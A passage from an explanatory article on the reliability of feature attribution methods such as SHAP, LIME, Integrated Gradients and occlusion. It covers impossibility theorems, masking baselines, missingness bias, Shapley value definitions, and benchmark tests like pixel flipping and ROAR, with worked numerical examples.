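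Leave-one-out scores separated the two kinds of answer only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the whole context, at the exact word in dispute, reached 0.79 on average. Abbas and colleagues still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what information the model had stored rather than what information it used. The false date is a better test because the passages and the model's memory then lead to different answers. When a passage is deleted instead, the model can still give the same answer from memory.

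## What mathematics shows about attribution scores

Shapley values could not distinguish the OR network from the AND network, so they did not show what covering one ear would do to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that the same thing can happen at any input of a sufficiently flexible model. Their theorem applies when people use such scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, as they often do. A rejected loan applicant needs to know this to decide what to change, a task that researchers call algorithmic recourse. Been Kim, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the 2019 charge, but readers can check the proof for themselves.

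### The same score for opposite behaviour

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it has the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, here with the average output over the baseline as the base value:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline.

When a model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … , a linear attribution method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

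Take a model with one feature, whose value is 2, and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(2) − f(0), whichever method computes it. Three simple functions show how little this reveals about what happens close to 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| g(x) = 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
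| h(x) = 7 − 6x up to x = 1, then x | 7 | 2 | −5 | 1 |

The functions f and g get the same score, but raising the feature slightly raises f and lowers g. The functions f and h are identical from 1 upwards, yet their scores are 2 and −5. Integrated Gradients gives g a score of 2, as SHAP does, because the slope of g is 3 along the first half of the path and −1 along the second. The average slope is therefore 1, which is multiplied by the path's length of 2.

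The proof uses the same construction. For any behaviour near x and any score, we can extend the function with a straight line outside the neighbourhood of x and tilt the line until the average output over the baseline produces that score. By linearity, this one-feature function can be part of a model with many features without changing the feature's score. So there are always two models with the same scores where one rises with the feature near x and the other falls.

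Suppose a user has a rule for turning scores into the answer "rising" or "falling". Because the two models have the same scores, the rule gives "rising" with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one, which averages to 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as an all-black image or a single distant training example does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that show the behaviour in question with straight pieces attached. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and their scores do determine how the output responds. The proof covers the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard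 to the ones that remain. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved it.

Making the neighbourhood smaller does not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the line can always start just outside it, but a plain gradient gives the correct answer if the neighbourhood is small enough. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues had earlier shown that attributions that vary continuously with the input can lead to wrong advice near inputs where the right direction of change reverses, whereas the newer theorem applies at every input.

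Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but it also gives f and g the same score, because replacing the feature with 0 lowers both outputs by 2. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions. For such models, occlusion gives exactly the same scores as SHAP if both use the same baseline. So does LIME when it works by masking, provided that the regression has enough masks and no penalty on its coefficients. All these scores are correct as measures of contribution, but it is a mistake to read them as slopes.

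### Typical models and direct queries

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that misleading models exist, but training might seldom produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the score has the wrong sign across a simple family of models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, explained at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope there is 2a − 1. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of ½, the score is a/2 − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2, the slope is positive but the score is negative, which happens in about 29% of draws.

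Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, rather than only random parabolas, on five tables of data, such as credit applications and the ages of abalone, and on three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. Then they checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output and identified the features that changed it most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. But the version of LIME they used adds small random noise to feature values instead of masking them, so this result does not apply to the version that most people use for images and text.

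On the images, every method performed close to chance, but the features were single pixels, which few heatmap users would ask about. The results on tabular data are more informative because gradients did well there, which shows that these networks behaved simply enough for a local method to describe them. SHAP did poorly there because it compares an input with the rest of the data, while the test concerned small changes to the input.

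A user who can state the question precisely can often answer it by running the model. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and a user wants to know whether raising a watermark pixel by up to 0.05 ever raises the output by 0.01. If the output rises that much at some pixel value, it must be above its starting level everywhere within 0.01 of that value. Five runs at steps of 0.01 are therefore enough to detect such a rise.

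The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random runs would detect such an effect with over 90% probability. This assumes that the strongest response lies well inside the range of values tested. If it lies at a corner of that range, where all ten pixels are at their limits, detecting it would take about a thousand times as many runs.

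Occlusion queries the model directly, because its score is the exact drop in the model's output when a grey square covers a given position. Bilodeau and colleagues note that mask-based methods, such as RISE and the learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi, have done better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients in many tests. However, no theory yet establishes which questions the mask-based methods can reliably be used to answer.

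### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of random samples grows. They studied the version for tables, which generates random rows instead of covering up parts of the input. It first divides each column into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data. It then compares each generated row with the row being explained, recording a 1 for each column where the two values fall into the same bin and a 0 otherwise. These zeros and ones are the surrogate model's only inputs.

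Garreau and von Luxburg assume that the model is linear, with slope aⱼ for feature j, and that the features are independent and normally distributed. They also leave out the penalty that LIME normally puts on large coefficients. Their formula for the limit then amounts to

βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of feature j inside the bin − mean of feature j outside it),

where both means give more weight to samples near the explained row. The reason is that the bins are independent of each other, so the regression simply compares the average output inside a bin with the average outside it.

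This result is partly reassuring. A feature that the model does not use has a slope of 0, so its coefficient is also 0. With enough samples, the explanation stops changing between runs.

But the difference between the two means can have either sign. If someone's income falls into the lowest bin, all the values outside the bin are higher, so LIME gives income a negative coefficient even though the model's output rises with income. As with SHAP, the sign shows whether the current value raises the output relative to other values, not how the output would change if that value increased.

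The difference can also be zero. For a value in a middle bin, the samples outside the bin lie on both sides of it, and at one particular kernel width their weighted mean equals the mean inside the bin. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight columns that the model ignored. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was 0, and by their formula it becomes positive at smaller widths. An important feature can thus drop out of the explanation even for a linear model, which should be the easiest kind to explain.

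*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by Garreau and von Luxburg, extends the analysis to the software's default settings. It again finds that LIME ignores features that a linear function does not use, but also that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the input space into regions and assign a constant to each. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for the limit when the features are words, and finds that LIME's explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

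*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for a smooth image model, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. Evidence about Integrated Gradients therefore has some bearing on LIME, at least for smooth models. LIME doesn't agree with all gradient methods, though. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives LIME's limit for a text model that uses attention and finds it quite different from the gradient.

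### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The kernel width determines which altered inputs the surrogate has to match. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this idea to eight methods by showing that each fits a linear approximation to the model over some set of altered inputs. These are masked copies for LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, noisy copies for SmoothGrad, and copies scaled down towards zero for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks to zero. This description does not apply to Grad-CAM.

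For example, the line 4 − x matches the function g from the table exactly from 1 upwards, but at 0 it predicts 4, where g is 0. The line through the points at 0 and 2, which corresponds to the score of 2, is exact at both points but predicts 1 at x = 1, where g is 3. Every straight line is off by at least 4/3 somewhere between 0 and 3.

Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. By this definition, even an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must have an error of at least d at some input. The explanation therefore fails in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

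The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may lie far from anything the user cares about, and if the model is linear, then d is 0 and the theorem sets no limit. But it does show that no method is best for all purposes, and it explains why two correct methods can disagree. Han and colleagues also give the example of f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 both with and without the feature, so every method that only switches the feature on and off gives it a score of 0, although the slope at that point is about −3.14.

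The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests that compare methods, so a test that deletes features favours methods that work by deleting them. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy from national statistics and repayment from credit records. When they set the features with the lowest scores to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients worked best for identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise to those features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad worked best.

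### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

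One example is the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃), with the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and the output 0. Holding x₁ and x₂ fixed is enough to keep the output at 0, and no other minimal set of features does so. This makes x₃ irrelevant, since it can affect the output only when x₁ is 0. If missing features take the values 0 and 1 equally often, the Shapley values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and 1/8 for x₃. The irrelevant feature therefore gets a nonzero score, though it is the smallest in magnitude.

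Huang and Marques-Silva show that the order can also be wrong. A function with two on/off features and a numerical output is enough to produce this:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose both features are 1. The output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₂ is irrelevant, but changing x₁ to 0 changes the output to 0. The average output is 1.5 when neither feature is known. Learning x₁ first lowers the average to 1, and learning x₂ then changes nothing. Learning x₂ first lowers the average to 0.5, and learning x₁ then raises it to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore ½ · (−0.5) + ½ · 0.5 = 0, and that of x₂ is ½ · 0 + ½ · (−1) = −0.5. Only the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, because x₂ strongly affects the output when x₁ = 0, and the averages taken with x₁ unknown include those inputs.

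Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. But removing a criterion can change the result even if its Shapley value is exactly zero, as removing x₁ does here.

Occluding one feature at a time cannot give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, as long as the replacement is a value that the feature could really take. If changing one feature alone changes the output, every sufficient set must contain that feature, so it is relevant. But occlusion can give a relevant feature a score of 0, as it does for both ears in the OR network.

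Critics replied that a few constructed functions show little about Shapley values in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common such functions are. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, extend the examples to models with numerical outputs. Some of these models are smooth, in the sense that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so this kind of smoothness does not prevent the problem. Proving that arbitrarily many such functions exist does not show how often training produces one.

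The definition of relevance is also open to dispute. A Shapley value measures how much a feature's value shifts the expected output, averaged over the possible sets of other features whose values are already known, and in the example x₂ does shift it. Relevance is closer to what someone wants to know about a single decision, but it depends on every possible combination of feature values, however unrealistic. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score that is zero for every irrelevant feature. Calculating it requires a list of all the minimal sufficient sets, which they concede is hard to compute for complex models.

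### Correlated features and retrained models

Two 2026 papers overstate what the impossibility theorem proves. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that no method can have both completeness and linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from such methods.

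Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, add an impossibility result about global rankings of correlated features. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information. One training run may therefore produce a credit model that relies mostly on income, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio. Rankings that are faithful to each model must put the two features in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same after retraining is therefore unfaithful to one of the models, unless the two features are tied. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking without ties "complete", which is unrelated to the use of the word for scores that add up.

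One paper reports that SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also derives how unequal the scores of two equally useful features become in a type of model that adds up many small decision trees. The ratio of the scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features, so a correlation of 0.8 gives one feature about 2.8 times the score of the other. The paper adjusts this formula downwards to match its experiments.

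A proof-checking program has verified that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but this does not show that the axioms describe real models. The central result assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model, and that the instability comes from explaining only one of many equally good models. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP scores, and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. This gives a more stable account of the data, but it no longer explains the particular model that made a decision.

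## What happens when a feature is removed from an input

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a program can remove part of a photograph only by replacing its pixels with other values. The network then classifies a different picture. For the two cat networks, a table listed the output for every combination of visible and covered ears. Training does not provide such a table, so a network's output for a cat whose face is covered by a grey square is an extrapolation. Researchers call such an unfamiliar input out-of-distribution.

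Other kinds of data have the same problem. Deleting a word from a sentence moves the later words up by one position and may make the sentence ungrammatical. In a table, replacing a toddler's height with the column's average may produce a record of a toddler who is 1.7 metres tall.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that zero, which can seem neutral because it adds nothing to a weighted sum, is still an arbitrary choice if only part of the picture is zero or if the network adds constants to its sums. Zero also represents different colours in different software. It is black in raw pixel values, but many programs subtract the dataset's average colour before running the network, so zero represents that average.

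### Baselines compared on one photograph

Suppose that the feature to remove from the cat-and-dog photograph is the cat's head. Each baseline produces a different picture, and the drop in the "tiger cat" score answers a different question:

| Baseline | What replaces the head | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | a flat grey patch | What if a grey object hid the head? |
| Zero (black) | a flat black patch | What if that part of the picture were completely dark? |
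| Mean | a patch in the dataset's average colour | What if the head had the average colour and no detail? |
| Blur | a smudge in the head's own colours | Does the network need the fine detail, such as stripes and whiskers? |
| Another photograph | a piece of some unrelated picture | What if this area showed something random? |
| Inpainting | whatever a generative model paints to fit the surroundings | What does this head add to what the rest of the picture suggests? |

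Covering a feature with a flat colour cannot reveal its importance if the feature already has that colour. If the cat were black, blacking out its head would change few pixel values, and the head would get a low importance score however much the network relied on blackness. Inpainting can also fail, because a generative model given a cat's body will probably paint another cat's head, and the "tiger cat" score will hardly fall. The head's resulting low importance score correctly answers the question in the table, but it does not mean that the network ignores heads.

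*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that covering part of an image with a fixed colour does not necessarily remove the information there, and describes blurring and inpainting as good candidates for removing it. The shape of the patch can also reveal what it covers. For example, a grey patch with two pointed ears still looks like a cat's head.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much replacements disturb a network. They replaced random regions of photographs and recorded the probability that the network still gave to its original class. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, kept this probability highest. Pieces of other training photographs, which were natural images but did not match their surroundings, lowered it steeply. The choice of replacement mattered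 more than the number of regions, their shape or the network.

A high probability does not prove that a replacement is neutral, though. If the diffusion model paints a new cat's head, the probability stays high because the image again contains evidence for a cat.

### Missingness bias

Masking can also push a network towards particular answers, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. In one example, they took a photograph of a flatworm and blacked out either the patches that mattered most to the prediction, those that mattered least, or random ones. In each case ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave an unrelated answer such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The network seems to have classified the mask, since a picture full of black squares looks something like a crossword.

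The same thing happened across ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each picture, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few categories, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When a quarter of each picture was removed, most of the new predictions had little relation to the original ones.

This affects LIME because LIME fits its surrogate to masked copies. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different mask colours and compared the top-ranked patches. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction made with different mask colours agreed little more than random explanations would. They also tested whether blacking out the top-ranked patches changed the prediction. The prediction changed about equally fast whether the patches were ranked by the network's own LIME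 explanation, by explanations from two other networks, or at random. Because the test itself blacks out patches, we can't tell from this result whether the explanations or the test were poor.

Vision transformers offer a way around the problem because they split a picture into patches and process them as a set, so a program can drop some patches and run the network on the rest. When patches were dropped, a transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm, and its own LIME explanation beat the other three in the removal test. Dropping patches involves no mask colour, so the explanations did not vary with it. Blücher and colleagues later found that inpainting affected a transformer much as dropping patches did, even in its internal activations, which is some evidence that both methods come close to truly removing a feature.

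A network's training, as well as its architecture, affects how it responds to masking. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches missing, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. Blücher and colleagues compared two differently trained copies of ResNet-50. The copy whose training included heavily altered images still recognised the object when flat patches covered much of the picture. The same grey square can therefore distort one network's predictions but not another's, and a person cannot tell which network is affected by looking at the masked picture.

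In medicine the bias can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. The model correctly classified one complete scan as "tumour", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, which was still clearly visible. Over many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, stayed visible.

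If blacking out a patch of healthy tissue lowers the model's probability of "tumour" from 0.9 to 0.4, occlusion gives that patch a score of 0.5, and a doctor would see it as a bright spot on the heatmap.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. If q(c) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c and p(c) is the share of complete ones, then

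bias = Σ q(c) · log( q(c) / p(c) ).

Suppose a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and it would be 0 if the shares had stayed the same. The measure is crude. If a mask hides a tumour, "healthy" should become more likely, but the formula still counts that shift as bias. It also misses errors that cancel out between classes.

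Even a model with a built-in way to represent missing values can be biased. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, accepts blank cells and sends them down a default branch. On two of three tabular medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that this option may have made the bias worse.

### Two definitions of the Shapley value

There are two principled ways to draw the missing values in SHAP's f(S). Sarpong and Commey write them as

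marginal: f(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],
conditional: f(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal version draws the missing values from the data, ignoring the known ones, like pasting in a piece of another photograph. The conditional version draws only values that fit the known ones, as inpainting is meant to do. The two versions are equivalent if the features are independent of each other.

Take a lender with two columns. Let x₁ = 1 if an applicant has a high income and x₂ = 1 if the applicant lives in an expensive district. Suppose that each is 1 for half of the applicants and that the two always agree. Model f uses income alone: f = x₁. Model h is x₁ + 10·x₁·(1 − x₂), which adds 10 for rich people in cheap districts. No such people exist in the data, so f and h give every real applicant the same output. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the values are:

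| Known features | f, marginal | f, conditional | h, marginal | h, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| income only | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| district only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For model f, the district's score is

marginal: ½ · (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0,
conditional: ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25.

Income gets 0.5 under the marginal definition and 0.25 under the conditional one, so the conditional definition gives half the credit to a column the model never uses. For h, the conditional scores are again 0.25 each, but the marginal scores are 3 for income and −2.5 for the district. These large scores come entirely from rich applicants in cheap districts, who will never appear in the model's input.

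Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum defend the marginal version in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020). They distinguish a person's real income from the number someone types into the model. Real income and district influence each other, but changing one input to the program leaves the other unchanged, and only the inputs cause the output. They argue that one has to intervene on an input alone to find out what the program does with it, which leads to the marginal formula. On this view, the independent draws in the SHAP software give the right quantity, not just an approximation to the conditional one.

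Christopher Frye and colleagues argue for the conditional version in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020). Training does not constrain a model's behaviour on impossible inputs, so scores that depend on such inputs can be incorrect, as with h. They add that marginal scores can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. Model f does not use the district, yet it rejects everyone in the cheap districts, which the marginal score of 0 does not show. They propose estimating the conditional values with either a generative model that fills in missing features or a second model trained to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs.

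In *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues criticize both versions, the marginal for depending on extrapolation and the conditional for crediting features the model doesn't use. Conditional scores also depend on which redundant columns the analyst lists. If the lender dropped the district column, income's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, even though model f would not change. Kumar and colleagues argue that fixing such problems requires causal assumptions that the Shapley formula does not supply.

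Much of the disagreement over which version to use arises because people want to answer different questions. An engineer who wants to know what the code computes needs the marginal version, since conditional scores can't show whether a model uses the income column or the district column. A regulator who wants to know which groups the decisions favour may learn more from the conditional version. Kumar and colleagues are right that neither version can be interpreted safely without knowing how the features are related, and the conditional version also requires estimating that relationship from data.

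### Pixel flipping

Researchers also remove features to test how good an explanation is. Ancona and colleagues, for example, deleted the pixels of a handwritten zero in order of their ranked importance, a method called pixel flipping. Researchers then plot the model's output, which should fall quickly if the most important features are removed first and slowly if the least important are. The area under the curve summarizes each result as a number.

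Blücher and colleagues tested how much the grades given to explanation methods depend on the removal procedure. They built 40 procedures by combining five replacements for the removed features, four numbers of image regions and two versions of ResNet-50. They used each procedure to rank the same methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The methods were Integrated Gradients, other gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer) and a random ranking. Removing the most important features first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23.

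The choice of replacement for the removed features also changed which method ranked first. In a comparison of three methods, with the most important features removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked first when pieces of other photographs filled the gaps and last when a diffusion model filled them. With the least important features removed first, it ranked last with the photograph pieces and first with the diffusion model. A researcher could therefore design a benchmark that a favoured method would win. Under the most disruptive replacements, a random ranking of features beat established methods.

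They propose to subtract one area from the other:

score = area (least important first) − area (most important first).

A disruptive replacement lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out, and a random ranking scores 0 on average. This reduced the number of rankings from 23 and 17 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were about neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

Blücher and colleagues used this score to compare perturbation methods with other explanation methods. Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same simple inpainting as the test and 0.40 with the least suitable replacement they tried. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, a form of occlusion with inpainting 0.33, plain gradients 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. Shapley values therefore did well on images, although Bilodeau and colleagues had found them close to useless there for predicting the effects of small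 changes to single pixels. But the test removes image regions, and Han and colleagues showed that such tests favour methods that work by removal. The ranking is reproducible because the 40 procedures agree, but their agreement doesn't show that it would hold for another kind of question.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the shock of an unfamiliar picture. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

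1. Compute an explanation for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further it falls, the better the explanation.

The new network's training images included flat patches, so these are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting, using three image collections, and compared the explanations against random rankings.

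On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar. This is strong evidence against simple deletion tests, at least when they scatter the deletions over most of a picture.

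Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, another gradient method, did no better than a random ranking, and averaging them with SmoothGrad made the results worse. Only two variants clearly beat a random ranking. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. The study tested 18 methods, all of them gradient methods or built on gradient methods. It did not test occlusion, LIME or SHAP, and Hooker and colleagues caution against treating their basic methods as representative of others. Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2019 charge, also co-wrote this study.

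Two later papers did include perturbation methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR10, a set of very small images. With Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Extremal perturbations, the learned masks of fixed area, were among the best methods. In *GANMEX* (2020), which is about explaining why a network chose one class over another, occlusion with a baseline from a generative model did best. These results do not support extending the 2018 conclusion to all perturbation methods.

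ROAR can also be unreliable, because it grades explanations of one network by the accuracy of another. Suppose a network recognises cats only by their ears and an explanation correctly highlights them. A new network trained on images without the ears can learn to use whiskers, so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a poor grade. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the drop in accuracy, so they test several removal levels.

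The mask can also give the retrained network new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels that show a cat, removing them leaves a cat-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. The CIFAR10 study had raised the same suspicion, and smoothing the maps from its own method made that method's results similar to those of the leading methods.

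Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that negative scores cause a further problem. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so pixels with negative scores, which count against a class, remain and may show the object itself. In a photograph of a kite, the bird's outline was still visible after ROAR removed 90% of the pixels, because parts of the bird also suggested other classes. Retrained networks could then use the outline to recognise the bird.

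Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer on the altered images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. They reproduced Hooker and colleagues' finding that gradient methods perform poorly under ROAR, but with the new procedure Integrated Gradients beat plain gradients and SmoothGrad on three small datasets.

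But part of their argument is circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to score best for theoretical reasons, and they count that result as support for the new test. Their own large-scale experiment also produced an exception on a transformer, where the Integrated Gradients ranking was barely distinguishable from a random one. The area between the curves for keeping and for removing the top-ranked pixels was only 3.3 on that model, compared with 21.5 on ResNet-50.

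### Recalibrating the model

Retraining a network to handle masked inputs takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different network from the one that needs explaining. Two recent methods instead correct the original network's outputs without changing the network.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) reports that masking features often ruins a model's calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The paper's remedy, ReCalX, divides the raw class scores by a temperature T before the network converts them into probabilities. It uses a separate T for each level of masking, such as 0–10% or 10–20% of the features, and chooses the value that best fits the true labels of masked validation examples.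 The experiments used 200 examples per level, with ten masks each.

For ResNet-50 with masked features set to zero, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error across masking levels from 0.418 to 0.013. Ordinary recalibration on unmasked images reduced that error to 0.181 for ResNet-50 but raised it from 0.262 to 0.306 for a vision transformer. On tabular data, ReCalX's gains ranged from 7% to 92%.

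With ReCalX, explanations from LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature removal also became more stable on average under tiny changes to the input. In a remove-and-retrain test on electricity data, dropping the three features that Shapley values ranked highest raised the model's loss by 33% with ReCalX and by 24% without it. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that recalibrated explanations agreed better with the image regions that people consider important. This agreement makes the explanations more plausible, but the retraining result is better evidence that they are faithful to the model, although it is subject to ROAR's weaknesses.

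Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared difference ≤ 2 · (largest calibration error) + √(8 · log(1/δ)).

The bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary confidence levels. At 95%, its last term alone is about 4.9, but the mean squared difference between Shapley values computed from probabilities can never exceed 4, because those values lie between −1 and 1. The support for ReCalX therefore comes from the experiments.

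A temperature changes how confident a model is but not which class it ranks highest. Suppose a masked brain scan gets a raw score of 4 for "healthy" and 2 for "tumour". Without correction, the probability of "healthy" is 0.88. With a temperature of 4, it falls to 0.62, but "healthy" remains the more probable class.

MCal, a method by Sridhar and colleagues, can reverse such a result. It replaces the raw scores z with Wz + b, where the matrix W can mix the classes' scores and the vector b can raise or lower each one. Lowering the "healthy" score by 3 would leave 1 for "healthy" and 2 for "tumour", so the prediction would change to "tumour". MCal learns W and b from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected output for the masked input matches the model's original answer for the complete one. Like ReCalX, it works best with a separate correction for each level of masking. For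 four diagnoses, W and b contain only 4² + 4 = 20 numbers, and training takes seconds.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning on masked inputs. Fine-tuning was better on the brain scans, leaving a bias of only 0.0007, and it usually beat a version of MCal that used a single correction for all masking levels. On the brain scans, LIME gave less weight to the image borders after the correction. The patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved more of the model's original confidence when everything else was masked. But MCal is trained to make predictions on masked inputs match those on complete inputs, so this measure could improve even if the patch ranking stayed the same.

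MCal needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial language models do not provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. For the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, W and b would contain about a million numbers. With MCal, the explanation also describes the scores of the corrected network, although the network may have made the original decision without the correction.

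## Tests on models whose behaviour is known

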